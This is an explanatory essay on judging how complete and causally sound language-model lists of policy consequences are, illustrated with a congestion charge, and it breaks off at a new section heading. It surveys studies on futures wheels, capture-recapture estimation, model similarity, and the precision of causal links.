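In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) compared futures wheels (Glenn's rings of consequences) drawn by a model with wheels drawn by people. The wheels covered four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app for arranging assisted dying. Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each assigned an attitude such as "skeptical" or "enthusiastic", wrote three rounds of consequences. The program kept the harmful ones, removed duplicates and repeated the exercise 30 times for each use. Separately, 42 domain experts and 42 laypeople drew wheels, some with AI help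 and some without.

| Who drew the wheel | Unique risks per use of AI |
|---|---|
| Model copies (average per run) | 27–47 |
| Experts alone | 7–17 |
| Laypeople alone | 14–20 |
| Experts with AI help | 23–32 |
| Laypeople with AI help | 13–23 |

The model listed clearly more risks than the people did, and more of its risks were "systemic", meaning that they affected society at large. But experts rated the people's risks as more likely and more severe, so judging the lists only by the number of risks would undervalue the human ones.

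Fröhling and colleagues then showed 85 of the model's risks, for all the uses except the companion chatbot, to seven leaders in relevant fields. The leaders called the list broad and said it included risks they wouldn't have thought of, but they added 19 more. If all 104 risks are real, the model's list was at most 82 percent complete, since the leaders may have missed others too.

The 85 risks were a representative selection, so some of the 19 may have appeared in other runs. But at least one addition, the leaders' point that millions of discarded toys would become electronic waste, seems to reflect a real gap in what the models produce. When the researchers tried out GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, all three left out environmental effects almost entirely. A model is unlikely to have this gap for a policy whose main purpose may be cleaner air, but it could miss some other kind of effect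 just as consistently.

Engineers do a more formal version of the same task, called hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a system could cause harm. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) reports that when models from five vendors analysed three hardware systems, their thoroughness varied more than threefold, so relying on one model can mean getting a much shorter list. A perfect score can also mislead. In one of the paper's analyses, all 15 hazards had at least one unsafe action attached and all 156 unsafe actions had a hazard, but the program guaranteed much of this by creating a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of error. Similarly, a congestion chain could have an indicator for every node and still leave out the effect on ambulances.

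### Estimating what two lists both missed

An evaluator can estimate the number of missing effects without knowing what they are, using a method statisticians call capture-recapture. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to 1896, when Petersen used it to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. A biologist tags and releases one catch of fish, then later makes a second catch. If two thirds of the second catch have tags, the first catch probably contained about two thirds of all the fish. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many defects remain in a product after several inspectors have searched it (*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, 2026).

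Suppose a model lists 20 effects of a congestion charge, a transport planner lists 18, and 12 effects are on both lists. The model found 12 of the planner's 18 effects, or two thirds, so its 20 effects are probably about two thirds of the total. That makes the total 30. If n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared effects,

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 20 × 18 / 12 = 30.

Together, the lists contain 20 + 18 − 12 = 26 different effects. The estimated total is 30, so about four effects are on neither list. The estimated completeness of the model's list is 20/30, or 0.67.

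The estimate is rough when the lists are this short. Webster and Kemp found that widely used formulas often give totals that are too small. Their own formula gives a total of 31 effects for this example, with a standard deviation of 4, so the number of effects on neither list could easily be one or nine.

Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, applied capture-recapture to causal statements such as "virus causes sickness". They compared three collections of these statements, drawn from Wikidata, the ConceptNet database and paid crowd workers. From the overlaps, they estimated that people recognize about 293,000 causes and effects, of which the three collections contained 5.8 percent. They also estimated that there are about 10.2 million links between causes and effects, of which the collections contained 0.2 percent. A consequence graph could likewise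 include nearly every effect of a policy and still omit most of the links between them.

These estimates depend heavily on how the researchers matched differently worded items. Berenberg and Bagrow merged two phrases if their similarity score exceeded 0.95. In the congestion example, suppose four of the 12 matches are missed because the planner worded them differently. The overlap falls to 8 and the estimated total rises to 45, though neither list has changed in meaning. Lists about different subjects also overlap less, which raises the estimate. Wikidata's entries included many names of chemicals and events, while the crowd workers mostly wrote one or two words, so the small overlaps may partly reflect a difference in subject, and the true total could be well below 293,000.

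### Two runs of one model are not two lists

The formula works only if effects on the first list are no more likely than other effects to be on the second. Running the same model again is the easiest way to get a second list, but it badly violates this condition.

Suppose a charge has 40 real effects. In each run, the model lists each of 20 obvious effects with a probability of 0.9 and each of 20 obscure ones with a probability of 0.1. On average, a run lists 18 obvious effects and 2 obscure ones, or 20 in total. Two runs share an average of 20 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1² = 16.4 effects, so the formula estimates a total of 20 × 20 / 16.4 = 24.4. Together the two runs list 23.6 different effects, so the evaluator would conclude that fewer than one was missing, when 16.4 actually are.

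Now suppose the second list comes from a planner who has an even chance of naming each of the 40 effects. On average, the planner also lists 20 effects, but only 10 of them are on the model's list.

| Second list | Shared effects | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 16.4 | 24.4 | 40 |
| The planner | 10 | 40 | 40 |

The estimate is right this time because the planner is no more likely to name the effects the model finds obvious than other effects. Two narrow specialists would cause the opposite error. An economist and a lung doctor might name very few of the same effects because each wrote about a different field, and the estimated total would then be far too high.

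Running the model more times doesn't fix the problem. Fröhling and colleagues found that the number of unique items levelled off after about 20 runs. The model had little left to add by then, but the list could still lack risks that the model never produces. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) found the same pattern with shopping questions. Ten calls to a model typically recovered 90 to 95 percent of the brand names that 15 calls had collected. Żatuchin warns against treating such a figure as a measure of completeness, because the 15 calls don't cover all possible answers.

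*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a version of capture-recapture for repeated samples. It uses the number of items that appeared exactly once and the number that appeared exactly twice to estimate the minimum number that the same sampling process has yet to produce. The estimate covers only that process, so if every run uses the same prompt about "transport impacts", it can't include effects that only a prompt about hospitals would bring up.

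### How alike different models' answers are

Recent evidence suggests that a second model's blind spots may differ little from the first's. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and scored the similarity of the answers with embeddings, as in the matching methods above. For the 25 models they report in detail, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, and some were identical word for word.

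Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is close to 0.1. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Jiang's pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs did, so some of the convergence was real. The evidence still lacked a comparison with people.

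In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made that comparison using 390 prompts across 13 languages. At least three people had also answered each prompt. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.657 between answers from two different people. Switching models therefore closes about half of the gap in variety between a single model and people. All 23 models had openly available weights, and some were very small, so the figures may differ for the strongest commercial models.

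In an earlier experiment with a task closer to listing effects, Wenger and Kenett (2025, *We're Different, We're the Same*) asked 22 models and 102 people to list creative uses for everyday objects such as a fork, and to take two other creativity tests. The models matched or beat people on the originality of individual answers, but their answers resembled one another far more than people's did. This held even when the researchers kept only one model from each family. A list can therefore look imaginative on its own but add little to another model's list.

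None of these scores can replace m in the formula, because a similarity of 0.75 doesn't mean that two models share 75 percent of their effects. An evaluator would have to match the effects one by one to find the real overlap. Still, all three models that Fröhling and colleagues tried listed almost no environmental effects, which shows that models from different developers can miss the same kind of effect. Pooling their lists would have produced a longer list that still had almost no environmental effects.

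Changing the prompt may help a little. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for metaphors, including one that told the model to avoid whatever most models would write. The answers spread out in embedding space and the most common idea became less dominant, but the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for design ideas. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

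Shared blind spots matter more as more people rely on the same few models. According to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), 60 to 69 percent of surveyed foresight practitioners use AI for early research, including horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change. If five agencies each ask a chatbot about a congestion charge, their lists may agree because the chatbots give similar answers. For capture-recapture, the second list should come from a person, perhaps a paramedic or a bus driver, who writes it before seeing the model's list. The leaders in the futures-wheel study had already read the model's risks when they added their own, so their additions can't be used to estimate the total number of risks.

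### Policies whose surprises are already known

An evaluator can test a model on old policies whose effects are already known. In November 1989, Mexico City banned most drivers from using their cars on one weekday each week, set by the last digit of the licence plate. *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City* (Lucas Davis, 2008) found no improvement in air quality. It did find signs that the rule had led to more cars on the road and a larger share of high-polluting ones, because drivers acquired another car to get around the ban. The evaluator could describe the rule to the model as a new proposal and check whether the model lists this effect.

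A model that does so may just remember Mexico City, which is a famous example in transport economics. Such leakage matters for forecasts in general, but for completeness it means that a correct answer doesn't show the model can find an effect nobody has written about, which is what a city with a truly new policy needs. Remembering the case is still useful when another city plans a similar ban. Changing the city's name won't do much to prevent recall, because the model can still recognise the case from the licence-plate rule.

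A harder test is to change the policy so that the famous surprise no longer follows. Under a congestion charge, a second car brings no advantage unless its type is exempt, because the driver has to pay to enter the zone in either car. A model that still predicts a rush for second cars is probably repeating the Mexican result even though its mechanism doesn't apply. Evaluators could also use surprises that researchers documented only after a model's training ended. For models trained before 2026, New York's faster ambulances might qualify, if nobody published the finding earlier.

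Even a well-designed test of this kind covers only the surprises that someone noticed. These are likely to be large, embarrassing to the government, or easy to measure. A model could find all of them and still miss the small, scattered effects that no researcher has studied.

### Sorting the additions

Every method so far gives a model a higher score for adding items, and a model can always add more, so an evaluator should sort the additions before counting them.

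| Group | What belongs in it | Example for a congestion charge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | A real effect, large enough to matter | Faster ambulances |
| Trivial | True, but too small or too general to affect a decision | The city prints new road signs |
| Wrong | Not an effect of this policy | Households buy a second car to avoid the charge |
| Not yet judged | Possible, but too vague or too poorly studied to classify | Neighbourhood life changes |

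The leaders in the study by Fröhling and colleagues rejected items for reasons that fit these groups. Some risks were too generic. One leader said that "data breaches happen all the time" and would happen with any AI product. Others, such as griefbots causing a collapse of social cohesion, had no believable causal connection to the technology. "Changes in family values" could mean almost anything, and an item that vague should stay unjudged until someone rewrites it.

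Sorting also changes the estimate of how many effects are missing. In the example with 20 and 18 effects, the planner's list had six that the model's lacked. Suppose experts have confirmed all 20 of the model's effects, and find that two of the planner's six are relevant, one is trivial, one is wrong and two are hard to judge. Without the trivial and wrong effects, the planner's list has 16, the estimated total falls from 30 to 26.7, and the estimated number on neither list falls from four to about three. If the two that are hard to judge also turn out to be wrong, the estimates fall to 23.3 in total and about one on neither list.

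If all six had been wrong, the estimate would have been 20, which would make the model's list complete. The extra 10 in the original estimate of 30 would then have come entirely from the planner's mistakes. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* gives the general rule. When one list is complete and correct, errors on the other list inflate the estimated total by a factor of one divided by the other list's precision, which here is 18/12, or 1.5.

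Lists also need to be checked for duplicates. The model's list of 21 risks from companion chatbots includes "widespread mental health decline burdens healthcare systems", a population-wide deterioration in health that increases healthcare burdens, and a global rise in mental health emergencies that strains health services. A strict editor might count these as one risk, but the program that compared the items to remove duplicates kept all three.

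Experts will not always agree on which group an item belongs in. The leaders considered about 75 percent of the model's risks systemic, while the larger panel of experts recruited online put the figure at 93 percent. An evaluator should therefore report who did the sorting and how many items remain unjudged, without counting the unjudged ones as right or wrong. For a congestion charge, an item such as "higher rents just outside the zone" should stay unjudged until there is evidence that the charge would cause it.

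## Causal support: whether each link is real and direct

Rents just outside a congestion zone might rise after the charge begins, because people like living where they can still drive for free. They might instead fall, because drivers now park there and walk in. Both explanations sound reasonable, and a language model could write either one as a link, but only evidence about rents can settle which is right.

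A link is plausible if a well-informed reader can think of a way for the cause to produce the effect. Causal support also takes evidence from the setting in question, and a direct link is one that no other node carries. More exactly, A is a direct cause of B if changing A would still change B while every other node stayed fixed:

E[B | do(A = 1), do(Z = z)] ≠ E[B | do(A = 0), do(Z = z)] for at least one z

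Z is all the other nodes, E is the average value, and "do" means that somebody sets a quantity instead of just observing it.

| Link | Plausible | Supported | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charge → less traffic | Yes | In New York | Yes |
| Less traffic → cleaner air | Yes | In Stockholm, but hardly in New York | Yes |
| The charge → fewer asthma attacks | Yes | In Stockholm | No, if the graph contains "cleaner air" |
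| The charge → lower retail sales | Yes | Not in New York | Yes, unless the graph has a node in between |

Suppose an analyst draws a direct link from the charge to asthma as well as the path through cleaner air. If the charge affects asthma only through the air, the graph counts the same benefit twice. The extra link also makes the graph wrongly predict fewer asthma attacks in New York, even after the analyst learns that the toll barely changed the air there.

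### When people judge plausibility

People can check a chain by reading it and judging each link. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues took 276 cause-effect pairs from arguments about climate change on Reddit and X. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to write every chain of steps that could connect each cause to its effect. Ten master's and PhD students in communication then judged 36 chains written by OpenAI's o1, with four students judging each chain. By majority vote, they accepted every link in 27 of the 36.

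That result is weaker than it looks because the students barely agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.084, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models' verdicts didn't predict the students' either. For each of 18 cause-effect pairs, the researchers had picked the chain that models were most inclined to accept and the one they were most inclined to reject. Students and models disagreed on half of these chains, the rate expected if the models had judged at random.

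One of these chains runs from climate change to ocean acidification, the death of shell-forming organisms, collapsing fish populations, and finally species at risk of extinction. All four students accepted it, while most models rejected it. Strictly speaking, its first link is wrong. Seawater becomes more acidic because it absorbs carbon dioxide, the same gas that warms the climate, so the two problems share a cause. Someone who knows that both are real and related can easily miss that climate change doesn't cause the acidification.

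The models were also unreliable in judging which way a link runs. When the researchers reversed the generated links and asked whether the effect caused the cause, the models answered yes about half the time. Some of those answers may be right, because causation can run both ways. Melting ice, for example, exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more heat and melt more ice. But the answers also depended on grammar. "Does X cause Y?" and "Is Y caused by X?" mean the same thing, yet the disagreement scores between the two were 0.25 to 0.51 on the reversed links, compared with 0.09 to 0.24 on the original ones.

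In an older study closer to policy, *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write short stories about harms from AI in the news media, then rewrite them as if the European Union's transparency rules for AI applied. They showed 117 pairs of stories to 234 online raters. The original stories scored 3.94 out of 5 for plausibility, and the rewritten ones scored almost the same. Average severity was 3.66 for the originals and 0.38 points lower for the rewrites.

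In one story, a reader called Mary cannot escape a stream of partisan articles. In the rewritten version, a label reading "AI-generated" makes her suspicious, and she looks for articles by people with other views. Raters rightly found this version much less severe, because the label works in it. Their ratings provide no evidence about whether labels affect real readers this way. A third version, in which Mary ignores the label, might have seemed just as plausible. Barnett and colleagues describe their results as perceptions and recommend the method as a first step before experiments or pilot schemes.

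### Testing every pair of nodes

A stricter test compares a model's links with a reference graph that experts have published. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) used six such graphs. For every ordered pair of nodes in each graph, a model answered yes or no and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The 12 models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had between 4 and 72 billion parameters.

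The researchers used five prompt styles. The simplest gave only the subject and the names of the two variables. The others added definitions, a request to reason step by step, five worked examples, or both the request and the examples. Altogether they put about 2.5 million questions to the models.

Recall, the share of reference links the model found, was higher than precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph. The table gives averages for the five larger models, along with the precision of a program that answers yes to every pair.

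| Reference graph | Nodes | Links | Recall | Precision | Precision if always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (lung disease) | 7 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| River Status (ecology) | 15 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| COVID (vaccine risks and benefits) | 20 | 26 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Coal Gasifier (industrial risk) | 39 | 39 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 70 | 123 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
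| Munin1 (nerve and muscle tests) | 186 | 273 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The models' links clearly reflect some knowledge, since their precision is about two to six times that of the program. But on the three largest graphs, more than nine in ten of the models' links are wrong when checked against the reference.

Error rates were highest for pairs that were causally related, but not by the direct link in question. Models claimed a direct link for 40.0 percent of the pairs that the reference graph connects only indirectly and 36.0 percent of those it connects in the opposite direction, compared with 28.2 percent of all other unlinked pairs. Munin1 strongly influences these pooled rates because it supplies 83 percent of the pairs, but the error rate was higher for indirect pairs than for the other unlinked pairs on all six graphs, and higher for reversed pairs on five.

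Of roughly 712,000 wrong links, about 637,000, or 89 percent, were in the remaining group, where the reference graph has no path from the supposed cause to the supposed effect. Near misses are therefore a minority of the errors despite their higher rate, at least on graphs like these.

The wording of the prompts may explain some of the indirect errors, but not all of them. The templates contain the question "Does A cause B?", and direct causation comes up, if at all, only in the request for a confidence score or in the worked examples. A model that answers yes for a congestion charge and asthma has therefore answered the question correctly. To test whether the wording was responsible, Kumar and colleagues gave four of the models a different prompt with three choices: A directly causes B, B directly causes A, or no direct link. On Munin1, the models still drew links for 13 to 91 percent of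 the pairs that had none, depending on the model.

Each reference graph is one group's view of a subject, and experts who divided that subject into different steps would have drawn different direct links. Some of the links counted as wrong may be real.

### Stated confidence and agreement

High stated confidence did not distinguish sound links from wrong ones. Among the wrong links with a readable confidence score, 80.8 percent of the indirect links and 84.6 percent of the reversed links scored at least 80.

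Kumar and colleagues also measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores would give 0.5. The AUROC for stated confidence averaged 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones, both worse than chance.

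The wording of the prompts probably explains part of this. Three of the templates ask for a confidence "that A directly causes B". A model that answers "No" and "5%" may well be nearly certain that A doesn't directly cause B, but the researchers' formula treats it as only 5 percent confident in its "No". The ambiguity doesn't explain the wrong links, though, because "Yes, 90%" means the same thing under either interpretation.

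Counting how many of the five prompts, or how many of the models, led to the same answer worked better than relying on a number that the model writes. Agreement across prompts reached an AUROC of 0.77 for the larger models, and agreement across models reached 0.69 for the smaller ones. This is probably because a guess is more likely to change when the prompt is reworded than an answer with a firm basis in what the model has learned. Keeping only the links that at least four of the five prompts supported removed 44.7 percent of the larger models' links and raised precision from 0.25 to 0.33, but lowered recall.

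The advantage over the other kinds of confidence was not statistically significant, but with only six graphs it could not have been. The smallest p-value the researchers' test can produce with six graphs is 2/2⁶, or 0.03125. Correcting for the six comparisons among four kinds of confidence multiplies this by six, to 0.1875, which is the lowest value they report. This is the value one would expect if one kind of confidence beat another on all six graphs. Confirming the difference would take more graphs.

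To check the predicted consequences of a congestion charge, an analyst could ask a model about each causal link in five different wordings, then look first at the links where the answers differ. Agreement among the answers is only limited evidence that a link is real, because a misconception common in the training data can turn up under every wording.

### How false links swamp true ones

Suppose a graph of a congestion charge has 20 nodes. Each could cause any of the 19 others, so there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. Say that 25 of these are true links, and that a model accepts 60 percent of the true links and 30 percent of the false ones. Then

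true links accepted = 0.6 × 25 = 15

false links accepted = 0.3 × 355 = 106.5

precision = 15 / (15 + 106.5) = 0.12

About seven of every eight links in the finished graph are false, even though the model rejects 70 percent of false links. It would have to reject about 96 percent of them for half of the accepted links to be true. Performance varies a great deal with the subject, though. The larger models' precision was 0.41 on the COVID graph, which also has 20 nodes.

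A chain generator such as PPCR-IM gives the model a node and has it propose a few effects, so the model never goes through all 380 pairs and skips most of the false ones. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) describes the same shortcut for causal graphs. The model answers one question per node about its direct effects, but it has to commit to each answer before moving on.

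Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, used recent expert graphs to compare asking a model to judge every pair of nodes with asking it to propose effects node by node. Precision was higher with the node-by-node procedure, at 0.90 versus 0.26 on a graph of how COVID-19 affects the lungs and 0.69 versus 0.17 on a graph of Alzheimer's disease. Recall also improved on both graphs, so the gain in precision didn't come just from proposing fewer links.

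The same procedure helped much less with bus delays in Sweden, the subject closest to a congestion charge. Precision rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, and recall fell from 0.50 to 0.40. On a graph of COVID-19 complications with 63 nodes, node-by-node proposals had a precision of 0.06. The base-rate calculation is therefore too pessimistic for some chains, but having a generator propose links doesn't by itself solve the problem. The model in these tests also chose from a fixed list of nodes, whereas a chain generator makes up its own, so there is usually no reference graph to score them against.

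The pairwise study did not test frontier models. *MaSCoD* (Nakada, Nishiura and Splichal, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, a more capable closed model, on three graphs with 5, 6 and 11 variables. In this system, the model identifies third variables that might explain a relation before it classifies the relation as direct or not. This version found 53 to 94 percent of the reference links and accepted 18 to 29 percent of the false ones, which is not far from the figures in the example.

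Without that preparation, GPT-5.4 accepted only 2.6 percent of the false links on the largest of the three graphs, but it also found only 7 percent of the true ones. The procedure changed the balance between the two kinds of error far more than one would guess from the model's name. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and a graph of 11 variables is small, so how well a current model would do on a policy graph is still unknown.

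Nakada and colleagues defend a procedure that accepts too many links. They argue that a later step can remove a wrong link, but nobody may ever examine one that the model left out. This is a good reason to let a model propose links freely at first, as long as someone later removes the wrong ones. If the city's planners treat the graph as finished, the false links will stay in it.

### The "causal parrots" argument

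Perhaps better models will solve the problem. A well-known argument holds that scale alone cannot, because language models repeat causal statements without having causal knowledge. Matej Zečević and colleagues made it in *Causal Parrots* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns to predict text, so it learns which words tend to occur together and in what order.
2. Regularities of that kind do not by themselves determine what causes what.
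3. Text also contains many statements about causes, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", and a model can learn these like any other regularity.
4. When a model answers a causal question correctly, it may therefore be reciting such a statement, without anything inside it that represents how the world would respond to a change.

If this is right, correct answers about familiar links are not evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar ones. A model could accurately describe the effects of Stockholm's congestion charge and still have no basis for predicting the effects of one in a city with different streets, buses and weather.

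Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, give the claim about prediction a mathematical form. A language model breaks the probability of a text into one factor per word, each depending on all the words before it:

P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

A causal graph models each variable as depending only on its direct causes. In the sentence "Because it rained, the ground is wet, causing people to walk carefully," rain affects how people walk only by making the ground wet. Once we know the ground is wet, knowing that it rained doesn't help us predict how people walk. But a language model still uses the word "rained" when it predicts the end of the sentence.

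This difference is real, but it proves less than Wu and colleagues conclude. As they acknowledge, the word-by-word formula holds for any sequence, including one that a perfect causal reasoner wrote. So a model could still have learned something about causal structure in order to predict well, though nothing in the training guarantees it.

The premise about regularities also needs qualifying, because text includes reports of experiments and policy evaluations as well as records of things that happened together. A model that has learned the results of Stockholm's trial has second-hand evidence of what happened when a congestion charge was introduced, which is the only kind of evidence most transport planners have.

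One reply is that recalled knowledge is useful whether or not it counts as reasoning. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, whose 2023 work on causal questions did much to start this debate, proposed using models in place of the domain knowledge that analysts would otherwise collect from experts. Srivastava and colleagues, who include one of Kıcıman's co-authors, similarly argue that most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones, so even a model that only memorizes can fill in links among the familiar ones and leave the scientist more time for the rest.

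This seems right for consequence chains, except that recall is safe for some links and not others. A city can safely rely on a model's recall that a congestion charge reduces traffic, but a recalled answer from Stockholm about whether less traffic cleans the air would be misleading for New York.

Wu and colleagues argue that language models should not help decide whether a link exists or which way it runs. They would let a model guide the search for a good graph but would not count its answers as prior evidence, even with a low weight. Srivastava and colleagues disagree, and some of their results support them. They fed a model's links into the PC algorithm, a statistical method that tests whether two variables remain related once others are taken into account. For Swedish bus delays, F1 (which combines precision and recall) was 0.57 for the algorithm alone, 0.31 for the model alone and 0.67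 for both together.

However, the combination needs data on the variables in the graph, and a city planning its first charge has no data from its own streets with a charge in place. The algorithm could also use the data only to add links, not to remove any that the model had proposed.

### Reference graphs that models have memorized

Whether or not models can reason about causes, a test of that ability can be unreliable if they remember the answers. Many studies of causal graphs use a few famous examples from BNLearn, a public collection, and some of these examples date from the 1980s and 1990s. Srivastava and colleagues gave a model only the name of such a graph and asked for its nodes. It reproduced "Cancer" perfectly and most of "Asia". Memory is by far the best explanation, because reasoning about lung disease would not lead a model to the particular variables that the graphs' creators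 happened to choose.

They then tested models on four graphs that experts had published after the models' training data ended. A model working node by node had an F1 of 0.93 on the Asia graph but only 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. The Alzheimer's graph is harder for reasons besides being new. It has 11 nodes and 19 links, and its five experts disagreed so much that it includes any link on which two of them agreed. Some of the drop therefore reflects disagreement about the subject, but the comparison can't show how much.

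Kumar and colleagues ran a similar check and found signs that five models were already familiar with a graph, in each case AsiaM. Larger models also had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on AsiaM, with an average F1 of 0.68 compared with 0.48, while size made no difference on Munin1. If a developer cites higher scores on graphs like Asia as evidence of a new model's causal ability, part of the improvement may come from memorization.

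As with Mexico City's driving ban, a model that draws a correct graph for Stockholm's congestion charge may just be reproducing its training data.

### Checking a link against the literature

When there is no reference graph, a checker can look for each link in published research. Allein and Moens (2026), in *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, built a database for this purpose. Two experts extracted 653 cause-effect pairs from 170 statements in the United Nations' climate reports. The researchers then added every pair connected by a chain of these links, so if the reports state that A causes B and that B causes C, the database also contains "A causes C". This brought the total to 1,560 pairs. More than half are therefore inferred rather than stated in the reports, and some may be wrong, because A may not cause C even when both links are real.

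To check a generated link, a program searches the database for the link's two events by comparing spelling. It marks the link valid if the database has a path only in the same direction, invalid if it has a path in the opposite direction, and not verifiable otherwise.

When the researchers pooled the chains of nine models for the cause-effect pairs from X, the program could check only 545 of the 76,812 links, or 0.7 percent. Of those 545, 95 percent were valid. For about 95 percent of all links, the program couldn't find both events in the database. For most of the rest, it found both events but no path between them.

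The 95 percent accuracy figure measures only whether links point the right way between events that the reports already connect. The program marks a link invalid only when the database contains the reverse. If a model invents a link between two unrelated events, the program marks it "not verifiable", which doesn't lower the score. The score also can't measure whether a link is direct, since "A causes C" counts as valid even when the reports only support a path through B.

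Allein and Moens note that matching by spelling misses paraphrases such as "heavy rainfall" and "intense precipitation". Like embeddings, it can also confuse opposites. Their formula gives "increase in bus crowding" and "decrease in bus crowding" a similarity of 0.92, above the threshold of 0.75.

A checker could compare links about jobs, prices or shop sales with claims from economics papers. For *Causal Claims in Economics*, Prashant Garg and Thiemo Fetzer used a language model to extract claims from more than 44,000 working papers. They recorded whether each claim rested on a method designed to identify causes, such as a randomized trial. This record is very useful because a tested claim is a much stronger reason to keep a link than an untested one. The language model may have extracted some claims incorrectly, so a checker should still check the paper itself before relying on an entry.

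Reading the cited paper matters because a genuine citation can still fail to support its link. Suppose a chain about New York claims that less traffic will clean the air, and cites the Stockholm study. The study is sound and found this effect, but in a different city. If the chain cites the MTA's anniversary statement instead, the source covers New York but doesn't estimate what pollution would have been without the toll.

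A source can also cover the wrong part of the chain. A study that measures only a congestion charge and asthma visits may support the claim that the charge affects those visits without showing whether cleaner air was responsible. Research on air quality and asthma can't establish that the charge cleans the air enough to matter. And because congested cities are the ones that introduce charges, a study may find worse traffic in cities with charges than in those without, which a careless reader could cite as evidence that charges make traffic worse.

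Several citations may come from the same source. If the MTA took its pollution figure from the same Cornell research as Streetsblog, a chain that cites both has only one source for that link.

A checker can catch most of these problems by writing down the exact cause, the exact effect, the place and what the researchers compared for each source. The checker then labels the link "supported", "contradicted" or "no evidence found". A link with no evidence found may still be true. For example, this may be the only justified label for a claim about rents just outside a new congestion zone until someone compares them with rents in similar neighbourhoods farther away.

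## From single links to whole chains

Even if a checker finds good evidence for every link in a chain, the last effect may never happen. Each link carries some risk of error, and the risks build up along the chain. Links can also be true individually but fail to connect.

### How errors build up

A chain might have five links: a congestion charge reduces traffic, less traffic cleans the air, cleaner air prevents asthma attacks, children with fewer attacks miss less school, and children who miss less school do better in exams. If each link independently has a 0.8 probability of holding, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. For the whole chain to reach 0.8, each link would need a probability of about 0.96.

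Direction labels behave slightly differently, because two errors can cancel. If a model has the signs of two links backwards, the label at the end of the chain comes out right by luck. To see how often this happens, score a link +1 when its sign is right and −1 when it is reversed. A link whose sign is right with probability p has an average score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The scores multiply along a chain of k links, so the chain's average score is (2p − 1)ᵏ, and

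P(the chain's sign is right) = (1 + (2p − 1)ᵏ) / 2

With p = 0.8 and k = 5, the result is 0.54, little better than a coin toss.

| Links, each right with probability 0.8 | All links hold | The chain's sign is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Both columns assume that the links fail independently, but a model's errors often share a source. If it wrongly assumes that most drivers could take a bus instead, it will probably get several links wrong at once. If the five links, each with a probability of 0.8, all hold or all fail together, the chain's probability is also 0.8. If no two links ever fail together, it is 0, because the five 20 percent risks of failure add up to 100 percent. Without knowing how the errors are related, an analyst can only say that a chain is no more likely to hold than its least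 likely link.

An effect can still happen when one chain breaks, since the charge may cause it by another path. Exam results might also improve because quieter streets let children sleep, or because more of them walk to school. Suppose three chains of five links lead to better results, each with a probability of 0.33. If they are independent, the probability that at least one holds is 1 − 0.67³, or 0.70. But all three probably begin with less traffic. If they share that link, the figure drops to 0.64, and adding more paths that depend on it could never raise the figure above 0.8, the probability of the link itself. A graph can therefore be better evidence for an effect than any single chain in it, as long as the paths all lead to a change in the same direction.

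### True links that don't connect

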